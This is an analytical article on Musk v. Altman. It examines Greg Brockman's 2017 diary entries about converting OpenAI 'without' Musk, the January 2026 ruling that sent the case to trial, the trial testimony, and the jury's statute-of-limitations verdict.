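The word "steal" made this argument much stronger. Brockman had used it himself, in private, more than eight years before the trial, so OpenAI could not dismiss it as an exaggeration by Musk's lawyers. Altman testified two weeks later that it was difficult "to even wrap my head around that framing", Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. But Brockman, his co-founder, had framed the matter in nearly the same way in 2017. Altman argued that only a for-profit could raise the money OpenAI needed.

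Musk accused his co-founders of taking a charity away from its public purpose, but Brockman was worried about taking it away from Musk. Swift accurately summarised the remark as saying that it would be morally bankrupt to cut Musk out of the plans. Brockman did not write that a b-corp that included Musk would be wrong, and two months earlier all four founders had been negotiating one. Altman testified that Musk had at one point suggested taking 90% of the shares, according to California Insider.

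If turning OpenAI into a business robbed the public, it would have done so no matter who held the shares. The remark is therefore good evidence that Brockman thought he owed Musk something, but much weaker evidence that he thought a for-profit would betray the charity. This was awkward for Musk by the time of the trial, because he had dropped the fraud claims, which concerned what his co-founders owed him, and kept the claim about charitable trust.

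OpenAI also accuses Musk of using the charity for his own businesses. It says that in early 2017 he asked OpenAI to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driving software, and that Brockman, Sutskever, Karpathy and a colleague, Scott Gray, spent significant time on the work. If this is true, Musk wasn't careful with the non-profit's resources either, but that doesn't rebut the accusation against Brockman.

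### Brockman's two explanations

*OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that Brockman gave two accounts of the remark at trial. In the first, under questioning by Molo, he denied that the remark contradicted his commitment to OpenAI's mission. He said he thought he had meant that converting without Musk "would actually serve the mission", but that afterwards it would be "hard to look at yourself in the mirror".

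When his own side's lawyer questioned him, Brockman said he had been referring to the idea of voting Musk off the board. He said Musk had made it clear that he would start a competing AGI project if the others refused his terms.

In the first explanation, Brockman conceded that he had thought the act would be shameful and claimed only that it would have been useful. The second explanation helps him more, but it doesn't fit the wording very well, since he defined the theft as converting to a b-corp and did not mention the board.

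It does fit the circumstances. Musk was still a director in November 2017, so his co-founders would probably have had to remove or outvote him to convert OpenAI against his wishes. The same entry records Sutskever's moral objection to "kicking elon out". According to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, Brockman testified that he and Sutskever gave up the idea of a vote because it felt "wrong".

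On OpenAI's reading, the remark records something the founders were tempted to do but decided against while Musk was still involved. Musk left of his own accord three months later. Piedmont Exedra reported that Brockman told the jury this was the "end of an era" but that he mainly felt "relief" because the others were now free to pursue the mission.

They decided against the vote, but they created a for-profit after Musk resigned. How much his resignation changed depends on why Brockman thought the act would be wrong. Musk's departure removed the problem if the wrong was forcing out a colleague who was trying to help, but it made little difference if the wrong was building a company out of something Musk had paid for as a charity. Brockman's words support both readings, because he wrote "without him", which is about Musk's place in the venture, and "steal", which is about property.

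### What Musk knew about the for-profit subsidiary

Musk suspected that his co-founders wanted a for-profit long before they created one. He testified that the "final straw" came in 2017, when they turned against the terms they had been discussing with him, which he found "somewhat disingenuous". Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* quotes him as saying he felt that creating a for-profit was "what they really wanted to do".

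OpenAI decided in 2018 to create a subsidiary that could pay investors a return. Musk ignored the draft term sheet Altman sent him that August but replied to the draft press release Altman sent him the following March. According to OpenAI's motion for summary judgment, Musk asked Altman to "be explicit" that he, Musk, had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI".

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the subsidiary. Musk kept paying for office space until September 2020, about 18 months after he saw the earlier press release. WIRED reported that Zilis kept him up to date on OpenAI in the years after he left. She sat on its board for part of that time.

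Musk's reply to Altman is hard to reconcile with the idea that he thought someone was stealing a charity. He knew that a for-profit arm was coming and asked for a clarification about himself. He may have disapproved and wanted to distance himself, or he may not have wanted people to think he was profiting from a charity he had funded. Either way, he did not object to the subsidiary in the words OpenAI quotes. But OpenAI's lawyers blacked out other parts of their account of his response, so the public version may leave out something less favorable to OpenAI.

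Musk explained that he objected to only some kinds of for-profit arm. The 2019 subsidiary limited how much investors could earn, and he testified that OpenAI did not violate its agreements as long as investors' profits were capped. Fortune (2026) reported that when Savitt reminded him of this the next day, Musk replied that it "depends on how high the cap is". He said that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point".

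Musk dated his change of mind to Microsoft's later and much larger investment, which reached $10 billion in 2023. He recalled thinking that Microsoft would never donate that much, and "This is a bait and switch." He concluded that the non-profit would be "subservient" to the company. Savitt suggested that Musk had plenty of earlier chances to object. Musk answered that he would have sued sooner if he had thought the theft had happened sooner, according to Michigan Public. His knowledge mattered greatly to the outcome because the deadline for suing depended on it.

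KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) describes Musk as supporting a for-profit entity but objecting that this one had come to overshadow the charity. The distinction between a modest for-profit arm and a dominant one is reasonable, but it makes Brockman's remark less useful to Musk. Brockman was thinking about a conversion that excluded Musk, and OpenAI created a for-profit without Musk in 2019. If Musk did not consider that a theft, he and Brockman were using "steal" for different events, and the one Musk meant came about five years after Brockman wrote the note.

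### Whether anyone could steal it "from him"

Nobody owns a non-profit, so nobody could steal OpenAI from Musk in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's lawyers argued in their motion that he had not even given it his cash directly. He had paid into donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, where a donor takes the tax deduction immediately and can then only recommend which charities get the money. He had also given to YC, which acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, meaning it could accept tax-deductible gifts for a project that did not yet have its own tax exemption. The lawyers added that Musk had disclaimed any right to get his donations back. They cited a 1964 California Supreme Court decision for the rule that only someone with a definite interest in a charity's property can object to what happens to it.

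State attorneys general are normally responsible for policing charities. OpenAI is chartered in Delaware and headquartered in California, and both states give their attorneys general authority over such organisations, as Local News Matters explained. Musk applied for permission to sue on behalf of California's attorney general, but his application failed.

Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune in March 2025 that a donor without a binding contract "cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert to a for-profit entity". She compared Musk to a parent who cannot dictate whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. The comparison works for a donor who merely dislikes a charity's decisions, but a charity has less freedom than a grown child because it is legally bound to its stated purposes.

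OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged this limit. They cited a 1953 California case under which a purely charitable corporation holds everything it owns in trust for the purposes in its articles. OpenAI's original December 2015 certificate of incorporation committed it to funding AI research and to technology that would "benefit the public". It would try to make that technology open source "when applicable". In April 2020 OpenAI replaced the open-source wording with a commitment to try to distribute the technology for the public benefit. People who diverted OpenAI's assets from such purposes could fairly be accused of stealing from a charity, but the victim would be the public.

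Brockman probably wasn't thinking about trust law. When he wrote the note, Musk was a co-chair of OpenAI and a member of the corporation, and by his own estimate had provided 70% of its cash. So Brockman could reasonably have felt that OpenAI was partly Musk's, and that the others would be taking away Musk's say in something he had largely paid for.

The remark is a moral claim, and Brockman did not always put it so personally. In a January 2018 email to Musk and others about remaining a non-profit, he wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". On that view, OpenAI never belonged to Musk, though its founders could still wrong him by betraying his trust.

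### Whether a subsidiary is a conversion

OpenAI, Inc. still exists as a non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. By OpenAI's account, the foundation controls a public benefit corporation and owns part of it. It received a 26% stake in the October 2025 restructuring, then worth roughly $130 billion, according to Quartz (2026), though reports from the trial give the stake as 27%. Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion since 2019, owns 26%, so its financial interest in the business is almost equal to the foundation's.

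If "convert to a b-corp" means turning the charity itself into a company, Brockman never did what he had called morally bankrupt. He and Altman added a company underneath the charity, and the charity became much richer. When Molo accused him of moving the non-profit's assets into a for-profit "money-making machine", Brockman called this "a deep mischaracterization".

But the founders had used "b-corp" more loosely than that in 2017. Musk had wanted the non-profit to survive alongside the new company, and Bloomberg Law describes that year's plan as a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would have held a majority. When Brockman wrote about converting to a b-corp without Musk, he most likely meant a similar arrangement.

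OpenAI's public argument makes this reading harder to reject. OpenAI says that the founders and Musk agreed in 2017 on the structure it has today. If so, that structure is the b-corp they were discussing, and OpenAI now has it without Musk. It would then be hard for OpenAI to argue that Brockman meant something else by a conversion that November.

Molo's point about assets also holds despite the argument over legal form, because a charity can keep its name and its board while the valuable work moves elsewhere. Whether that takes something from the charity depends on what it gets in return, and Brockman's note doesn't show whether 26% was a fair price. His view of the business had changed by 2023, when he proposed a revised charter to the board, writing that "we've grown to regard capitalism not as a constraint" but as "a positive force". The board never approved it.

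OpenAI has a better defence in the words "without him". Musk resigned, ignored the term sheet and asked Altman to tell the public that he had no financial interest in the new company. Later, when OpenAI was valued at $20 billion, Altman offered him shares. Musk turned them down and told the jury the offer "felt like a bribe". He said it was not right for a non-profit to have shareholders, although in 2017 he had wanted most of the shares in the company planned around it. By 2019 his exclusion was at least partly his own choice, though he made it without knowing that Brockman had privately called converting OpenAI without him a theft.

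## The January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial

Musk's lawyers submitted Brockman's notes to Judge Gonzalez Rogers when OpenAI asked her to end the case without a trial. She refused on 15 January 2026. In the order, which FindLaw reproduces, she quoted the notes at length as background but used them in only one paragraph of her legal reasoning, about a fraud claim that Musk dropped three months later.

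### What the judge had to decide

A judge ruling on a motion for summary judgment asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the side opposing it, which here was Musk. She does not decide what happened, and if a document has two plausible readings, she must assume the one that favours him.

OpenAI quoted the 1986 Supreme Court decision *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* to argue that Musk needed "significant probative evidence". Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the same decision for her duty to draw justified inferences in Musk's favour. Both rules apply, so Musk needed more than minimal evidence, but he did not have to persuade her that his reading of the notes was right.

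She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive. Under this standard, the phrase means only that a jury might reasonably read them that way. She called the factual record undisputed but explained in a footnote that the two sides could still disagree about the "import or framing" of the facts. So OpenAI accepted that Brockman had written the words but disputed their meaning.

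The fraud claim had already passed an easier test, which required only allegations. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, found that Musk had adequately alleged fraud, and that the promises he described were more than "puffery", or vague enthusiasm that nobody should rely on. Three weeks later Musk filed his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), and its fraud count does not cite the notes. As evidence of Brockman's motives, it quotes a message in which Brockman hoped to enter the field as a neutral group concerned with humanity, which he thought was "the best way to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". People can believe in a mission and also expect it to attract talent, so the message is weak evidence of fraud. Musk's lawyers had much stronger evidence by January 2026.

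### OpenAI's three arguments on fraud

Fraud in California has five elements, and Musk had to prove all of them:

- a misrepresentation, which can be a false statement, a concealment or a failure to disclose
- knowledge that it was false
- intent to make the other person rely on it
- justifiable reliance by that person
- resulting damage

OpenAI argued that the assurances to Musk were "expressions of present feeling", not statements of fact. It cited a 2011 appeals court ruling that promises too vague to enforce as a contract cannot support a fraud claim. It argued that Musk never believed the assurances, and that he had stopped his major funding in August 2017, a month before he received them. It also said he had sued years too late.

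The last two arguments relied on Musk's deposition, in which he testified that in 2017 he had begun to think his co-founders were swindling him. If so, OpenAI argued, he could not have relied on his co-founders' assurances, and he should have sued by 2020. OpenAI's lawyers had blacked out the testimony in the public copy of their motion, but Gonzalez Rogers quoted parts of it.

None of the three arguments directly addressed what Altman and Brockman had intended, the question on which the notes were most useful to Musk. The judge cited the notes when she answered the argument about feelings.

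### How the notes entered the reasoning

Gonzalez Rogers applied the rule that a misrepresentation must be a knowingly false statement of fact. She also cited *Lazar v. Superior Court*, a 1996 California Supreme Court decision, which held that a promise "necessarily implies the intention to perform". A promise made without that intention is therefore a false statement, so private notes can help show both that there was a misrepresentation and that the speaker knew it was false.

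Next she listed the assurances from Altman and Brockman, then the lines from the November entry about commitment, a lie and not being honest with Musk. She concluded that "those statements" concerned a potential representation of fact, namely "the existence and maintenance of the non-profit structure of OpenAI". Although the phrase "those statements" follows the quoted notes, she must have meant the assurances, because Brockman had not shared his notes with Musk at the time.

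Her answer to OpenAI's argument is short. She did not discuss *Clay v. Koch*, the decision OpenAI had cited about a defendant who claimed to be "committed", or explain why being "enthusiastic" about a structure amounts to promising to keep it. But OpenAI's argument had a weakness she did not mention, which is that a statement about a feeling is false if the speaker doesn't have the feeling. If Brockman only told Musk what he would like, then his private notes on what he wanted are about the best evidence of whether he was telling the truth.

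In that paragraph, the judge wrote that the notes could suggest Brockman intended to deceive, but she cited nothing private from Altman. Her ruling still covered both men because OpenAI had defended them together. If Musk had kept the fraud claim, he would have needed other evidence of what Altman was thinking.

When the judge said at the hearing on 7 January that there was "plenty of evidence", she was referring to evidence that OpenAI's leaders had assured Musk they would maintain the non-profit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). Some reports conflated this with evidence of deception, which depends on whether the leaders meant those assurances.

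### The judge's quotations

Most differences between the judge's quotations and the text OpenAI published are harmless. For example, she replaced "him" with "[Musk]", and "this" in "another realization from this" with "[this meeting]", which is probably what Brockman meant.

Two changes in the fraud paragraph affect the meaning. In one, the judge altered Brockman's statement that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", replacing "we are" with "[he is]". "We" most likely meant Brockman and Sutskever, so her version presents a remark about both men as an admission about Brockman alone. The change is defensible, because if the two of them were not committed, then Brockman was not. It also avoids any hint that he was writing about Altman.

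Her other change is more serious. She wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed "because that representation would be 'a lie'". Brockman had written "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". She left out the "if", which made the commitment sound false whether or not a b-corp followed. She had quoted the whole sentence a few pages earlier, and the standard allowed her to draw inferences against Brockman. But people who read only the fraud paragraph, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduced, would have got a harsher impression of the notes.

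Fortune changed the same line differently, printing it as "[He] cannot say that we are committed". It called the notes the single most damaging piece of evidence that someone had lied to Musk when he donated. That is a reasonable view of the fraud case, but Fortune published it on 27 April, after Musk had dropped his fraud claims.

### September assurances and a November entry

Fraud depends on what a speaker intended when he spoke. Musk's fraud count quotes Altman's email of 21 September 2017 and a report that Zilis sent on 22 September, and OpenAI described the claim as resting on those two communications. Brockman wrote the disputed entry on 6 November, 45 days after Zilis's report. The entry shows what he thought at that point would be a lie to say, so it cannot directly prove that he lied in September.

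A jury could have inferred Brockman's earlier intentions from his later remark about "still" wanting the for-profit. It would then have had to decide whether he sincerely gave up the idea after Musk's ultimatum, even for a few weeks, and the November entry doesn't settle that.

Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss this gap. It matters less under her reasoning, because she treated the assurances as a series running from late 2017 into early 2018. She cited the September emails, Brockman's record of the November meeting, and his January 2018 message about trying to remain a non-profit, which he sent after writing the disputed entry.

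OpenAI had apparently accepted the longer period by the time it argued, according to the order, that the litigation "stems from" statements made in late 2017 and early 2018. Otherwise, it might have objected that Musk was changing his case, because the fraud count does not mention the January message.

The judge made one comment about timing, in response to a different objection. OpenAI had pointed out that Musk gave most of his money before he received the assurances, and she replied that this affected "Musk's damages or the limitations period, not actionability". In other words, false assurances can still be fraud if they came after most of the donations, but Musk could recover only what he lost because of them.

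That could have made the fraud claim fairly small. Musk alleged that he contributed another $10,275,000 after the September assurances, about 27% of the $38 million he gave in total. He listed OpenAI's lease as a further cost. But the judge found that the money he gave after leaving the board, just under $10 million, was for office space, so most of the $10,275,000 was probably rent, and Musk may have counted some of it twice in his complaint.

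Musk also alleged a longer-running scheme, in which "non-profit" and "open source" were "philanthropic hooks" for donors from the start. If he had proved it, the fraud would have covered all his donations. The notes give little support to this theory, because they show that Brockman wanted a for-profit in the autumn of 2017, but not that he had planned one when he helped found the non-profit in 2015.

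### Musk's suspicions and the deadline

On reliance, Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk's own testimony did not rule out his claim, because it did not conclusively show he knew he could not rely on his co-founders. He testified that he had felt tricked in 2017 and had come to suspect that they really wanted a closed-source company that maximised profit. But he also testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued", and he kept paying until 14 September 2020.

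Musk's payments are less convincing evidence than they might seem. He never resumed the $5 million quarterly gifts, though one might expect him to have done so if the assurances had satisfied him. But he kept paying the rent, which he might have stopped doing if he had believed none of them, and that was enough to leave the question to a jury.

A fraud claim in California expires three years after the victim discovers the facts, or has enough warning that he should have investigated. Musk filed his suit in August 2024, so the claim was too late if he discovered the fraud, or should have, before August 2021. OpenAI said the three years began in 2017, when Musk suspected a swindle, or at the latest in 2019, when he heard about the for-profit subsidiary. Musk said he did not discover the full extent of the fraud until 2023.

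The judge rejected 2017 as the start of the limitations period by referring back to her discussion of reliance. Her reasoning is weakest here, because reliance and the start of the limitations period are different questions. A person can suspect fraud strongly enough to have a duty to investigate and still partly believe the people he suspects. OpenAI had cited a California decision under which suspicious facts start the limitations period even without actual knowledge. However, the judge also cited a federal appeals decision that places an "extremely difficult burden" on a defendant who asks a judge to settle this question without a trial.

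Musk had a stronger response about 2019. Altman told him that investors in the new company understood "they should never expect a profit". But the company's cap on profits was "north of $250 billion", and the non-profit would share in the remaining returns only after the company reached that cap. OpenAI had also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the non-profit. The judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk about the transfer or the details of the cap.

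She also gave a different account of Musk's request that Altman "be explicit" about having no financial interest in the for-profit. OpenAI had presented the request as a reply to a draft announcement. According to the order, Musk did not reply to the draft, which Altman sent on 6 March 2019, and made the request five days later in response to press coverage. Either way, Musk knew that a for-profit existed, but he could plausibly say that he did not know how large it might become or how much of the non-profit had moved into it.

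In May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers declined to apply the deadline because she found that Altman's 2019 email did not concern OpenAI, Inc., the non-profit itself. In January 2026, she relied instead on the "competing narratives" about what Musk knew. Brockman's notes were of little help to Musk on this point because he did not see them until after he had sued. At trial, the jury decided the deadline question against Musk on the claims he had kept.

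### What the order decided

All four remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman survived, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported the same day. The judge relied on the notes for only one of them.

| Claim | Main reason it survived | Did the judge use the notes? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A jury could find that Musk relied on false assurances and sued in time | Yes |
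| Constructive fraud | It depended on the charitable trust claim | No |
| Breach of charitable trust | Musk could sue, and the terms of his gifts were in dispute | No |
| Unjust enrichment | The date when Musk discovered the alleged wrong was in dispute | No |

The charitable trust claim raised the largest legal question, whether a donor can sue. OpenAI relied on a 1964 California decision to argue that Musk had no definite interest in the money. Gonzalez Rogers read the same decision as widening the group of people who can sue, and noted that California courts follow a newer summary of trust law that allows the creator of a charitable trust to enforce it. She also did not think Musk's use of donor-advised funds prevented him from suing. If giving through an intermediary took away a donor's right to sue, she wrote, it would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable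 trusts".

She left the jury to decide whether Musk's gifts came with the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. She also left open whether Brockman had meant to deceive Musk. She dismissed Musk's claims against Microsoft for unjust enrichment and interference with a contract, but let a jury decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties.

### Reactions to the ruling

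Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told Bloomberg Law that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances. He went further than the judge, who had said only that a jury could read the notes that way. He then said that "their 'false faces must hide what their false hearts doth know'", adapting a line Macbeth speaks after resolving to murder his king.

OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a "pattern of harassment", and said it looked forward to demonstrating this at trial. In a long post on 16 January, it attacked Musk's brief for quoting "snippets" of the notes and did not mention the judge's ruling from the day before.

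Some of the post's complaints would not have applied to her ruling, because she had quoted words that Musk's lawyers cut. But she did not mention Sutskever's moral objection to forcing Musk out, or Brockman's ranking of a well-funded non-profit as his second choice. She did not have to weigh such passages against the others at this stage, so OpenAI needed to present them to the jury.

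## The notes at trial and the verdict

On Friday 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk to drop his fraud and constructive fraud claims, as he had proposed in his draft jury instructions, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). Brockman's notes were best suited to the fraud claim. Only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment went to trial against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. In a related claim, Microsoft was accused of helping them commit the breach.

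Musk's lawyers said they wanted a simpler trial, but the fraud claims had also lost most of their financial value. Musk had stopped asking for compensatory damages, which repay a plaintiff's losses. ChatGPT Is Eating the World explained that the judge had ruled Musk could not get punitive damages without them. Fraud was also hard to prove after Musk testified that in 2017 he had suspected a swindle.

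The two claims Musk kept were enough to support the remedies he now sought. Mekelburg and Burnson reported that he was asking for up to $134 billion, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm, and for orders removing Altman and Brockman from their jobs and making OpenAI a non-profit research organisation again. OpenAI had called these proposals a "legal ambush" two weeks earlier.

Dropping the fraud claims probably also affected whether the judge or the jury made the final decision. In federal court, the parties have a right to a binding jury verdict on a claim for damages, such as ordinary fraud, but judges have traditionally decided claims about trusts and the return of unfair gains. Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose finding she could adopt or reject, and planned to decide any remedies herself in a second phase.

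The notes could still help Musk with the remaining claims. If Brockman thought it would be wrong to convert OpenAI without Musk, jurors might infer that he knew the donations came with conditions. His wish for $1 billion was relevant to whether he had enriched himself unfairly. But Musk could win both claims without proving that Brockman had lied to him, so the notes were now useful mainly for persuading jurors not to trust Brockman.

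### Molo's examination

Molo called Brockman to the stand on Monday 4 May, the fourth day of testimony. A plaintiff may call a defendant as a witness and ask leading questions, as if cross-examining him. Brockman's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, could question him only after Molo had finished, so jurors first heard the extracts from the notes that Molo had chosen.

The jurors did not hear about a recent exchange between Musk and Brockman. Before they came in that morning, the lawyers argued over texts that the two men had allegedly sent each other on 25 April, the day after Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the fraud claims. According to Local News Matters, Musk asked about a settlement and Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk allegedly replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". OpenAI called this a threat and wanted Brockman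 to tell the jury about it. The judge refused, saying the defendants should have raised it while Musk was testifying.

Musk's alleged reply would have helped OpenAI argue that he was using the lawsuit to hurt a competitor. But jurors would have learned nothing from it about what Brockman meant in 2017.

The Verge's *OpenAI’s president does ‘all the things,’ except answer a question* called the journal Musk's strongest witness so far and Brockman "a close second". Brockman often objected to how Molo characterised things. "That sounds like something I wrote," he would say. "Can I see it in context?" When Molo skipped a word while reading evidence aloud, Brockman corrected him, even if the word was "a" or "the". Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026) says Brockman read entries himself, so he and Molo probably both read from the diary.

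Brockman had good reason to ask for context. Musk's lawyers had cut his words in ways that mattered, and one widely read report had dropped a "not" and reversed his meaning. But he also corrected a missing "the" that didn't affect the meaning, and this probably made his more serious objections easier to dismiss. The Verge compared his manner to a high school debate club.

Local News Matters described Brockman more kindly, as "generally calm and precise". It also reported that he said, "I still don't understand what I am being sued for." Molo used the remark to suggest that Brockman had no idea how far he had strayed from OpenAI's mission. The remark was less strange than Molo made it sound, because Musk had dropped the claims about what Brockman had told him ten days earlier, yet Molo was still asking about those assurances and whether Brockman had meant them.

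Molo also went through several deals between OpenAI and companies in which Brockman has a financial interest, and accused him of a conflict of interest. This was a more direct way to argue that Brockman had enriched himself than citing a question he had typed in 2017, because the deals concerned what he did as an officer of OpenAI.

### Brockman's account of the notes

Brockman generally defended the notes as "chain of thought", a way of thinking on the page. According to Ars Technica, he presented the entries as a stream of consciousness, not a straightforward log of what he did or felt.

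That description fits some passages, such as those about pushing Musk out, better than others. Brockman labelled the sentence about truly wanting the b-corp a "conclusion", and in September and again in two November entries he wrote about wanting a for-profit or the money it could bring. Jurors could accept that he wrote to work through his thoughts and still decide that he had reached a firm preference.

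On Tuesday 5 May, Eddy asked Brockman how it felt to have everybody reading his journal. According to Cohen's account, he replied, "Well, it's very painful," but added that there was "nothing in there that I'm ashamed of". In the November entry he had written that he wasn't feeling so great about what they were doing. He may have meant that he wasn't ashamed of the entries because they show him worrying about right and wrong. That is a reasonable defence of the notes, though it doesn't establish whether he acted on his worries.

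Eddy then questioned Brockman slowly about the 2017 negotiations. The Mendocino Voice reported that her detailed questions let him "build context" for the comments Musk's side had picked out. He described wide-ranging discussions about a for-profit subsidiary, a combination with Tesla and a cryptocurrency offering, and said the founders adopted none of these at the time. OpenAI had used much the same approach in its January post, but jurors could now hear the explanation from Brockman himself.

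Eddy also directed attention to Musk. Wang (2026) wrote in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that "the tables turned" on the second day, when Brockman portrayed Musk as someone who did not understand AI. Brockman testified that Musk had belittled a researcher, later a key figure behind ChatGPT, so badly that the person nearly left the field. The headline of Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026) resembled the story OpenAI wanted jurors to remember.

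This testimony helped explain why Brockman wanted Musk out, which makes him more sympathetic. It is a weaker answer to the accusation that he hid this wish from Musk, because he could have had excellent reasons for ending the partnership and still misled Musk about it.

### Credibility and closing arguments

Journalists disagreed about how much the notes had helped Musk. On 11 May, after Brockman had testified, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document, text message, or legal contract" in two weeks of testimony. Fortune had considered the notes very damaging on the fraud claims. On charitable trust, a smoking gun would have been something like a signed letter setting out the terms of Musk's gifts.

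A few days after Brockman testified, Cohen wrote that it was unclear how the diary would "play with the jury or judge". Gonzalez Rogers said that the trial, like many others, "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". By then Musk's lawyers were focusing on Altman. They presented hours of testimony about the board's attempt to fire him in 2023, including from the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Nears an Ego-Driven End* (2026) said they were trying to portray Altman as fundamentally untrustworthy, and noted that the case still depended on whether Musk's $38 million had created a charitable trust.

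This strategy made the notes less central, because they were Brockman's words and did little to show whether Altman was honest. Musk's own credibility was also in question, and he was "sometimes combative" with OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). As the trial became more of a contest between Musk and Altman, jurors had less need to decide what Brockman had meant by a particular sentence.

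The lawyers gave their closing arguments on Thursday 14 May. In *Closing time*, Lopatto (2026) described Molo's as a disaster. He stumbled over his words, called Brockman "Greg Altman", and told jurors that Musk wasn't asking for money, which the judge had to correct. Lopatto thought Molo had shown that many witnesses were liars but had offered little evidence for the legal claims.

Eddy put OpenAI's evidence in chronological order and, according to Lopatto, didn't pretend that anyone in the case was especially reliable. She used Zilis's testimony against Musk: "Even the mother of his children can't back his story." Savitt then went over the many times Musk "didn't recall" an important detail. He asked how a sophisticated businessman could have failed to read or understand the four-page term sheet Altman had sent him in 2018.

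Lopatto does not describe either side quoting the notes in closing arguments, and her list of the trial's best gossip doesn't include them either. Molo repeated throughout the trial that "you can't steal a charity", and Brockman's use of the word "steal" made him an obvious person to quote in support. But the arguments Lopatto reports from OpenAI's side were about what Musk had known and when, and the notes were of little use in answering them.

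Lopatto did not admire the defendants and concluded that "all these fucking liars deserve each other". Harris (2026) used the heading "A pox on both houses" in *Takeaways from the trial*. So the experienced reporters who thought Musk had a weak case did not necessarily think Brockman was telling the truth.

### The verdict of 18 May

The jurors, six women and three men, had to consider 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits. They began deliberating on the morning of Monday 18 May and finished in less than two hours.

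Gonzalez Rogers had already begun hearing testimony on remedies while the jury deliberated. Musk's first witness was C. Paul Wazzan, an expert who had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict.

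The jury unanimously found that both claims "are barred by the Statute of Limitations", in the official wording quoted in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026). Jurors reached the same result on the claim against Microsoft. They did not go on to the later questions on the verdict form about the alleged wrongs themselves.

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding as her own and dismissed the claims as untimely. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

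She had twice refused to end the case over the same deadline, but only because the facts were in dispute. After the trial, she could consider which side had the better evidence.

### The deadline and what Musk knew

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, the same period as for fraud, so the cut-off was 5 August 2021. The claim was too late if, before that date, OpenAI had committed the alleged breach and Musk knew or should have known about it.

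California courts generally allow three years to sue for unjust enrichment if the claim rests on fraud or mistake, and two years if it doesn't. A two-year limit would have put the cut-off at 5 August 2022. Fortune (2026) described a single three-year limit for the lawsuit.

The difference hardly mattered, because the two sides' dates were years apart. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it created its for-profit in 2019, well outside either period. Musk relied on Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which was well within both periods and which he said removed the caps on investors' profits. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was not aware of it, until then.

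The first argument was more ambitious. If the breach was not complete until 2023, nothing Musk learned in 2017 or 2019 could have started the three-year limitations period, because he could not sue over a wrong that had not yet happened. The second argument accepted that OpenAI might have done something wrong earlier and depended on Musk not having noticed it.

Musk's own evidence made the second argument difficult. He had early suspicions, and he had received the 2018 term sheet and, in 2019, a draft announcement of the for-profit. According to Daily Journal's summary, he also told jurors that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of it. He left the board in February 2018, so on that account he knew what they intended about six and a half years before he filed the federal suit. That account also makes his complaint sound more like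 a dispute over shares than over charity.

Musk could still say, as Gonzalez Rogers had accepted in January, that he did not know how much of the non-profit had moved into the company. But he was unusually well informed for a donor. Zilis kept him up to date for years after he left, and he had the money and lawyers to find out more if he was worried.

The jurors did not specify in their verdict which date they chose. They might have thought that any breach was complete by 2019, or that Musk should have investigated by then. They also found Musk's claim against Microsoft too late, even though it concerned the 2023 investment, which fell within the limitations period. So they probably saw the investment as a continuation of something Musk already knew about, not as a new wrong.

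Brockman's notes were awkward evidence for Musk on this question. Molo used them to argue that the founders were already thinking about breaking their assurances in 2017. Musk could reconcile this with his later date by saying the founders planned the theft in 2017 and completed it in 2023. But Brockman's definition of stealing the non-profit fitted the 2019 subsidiary better, and that date was too early for Musk to win.

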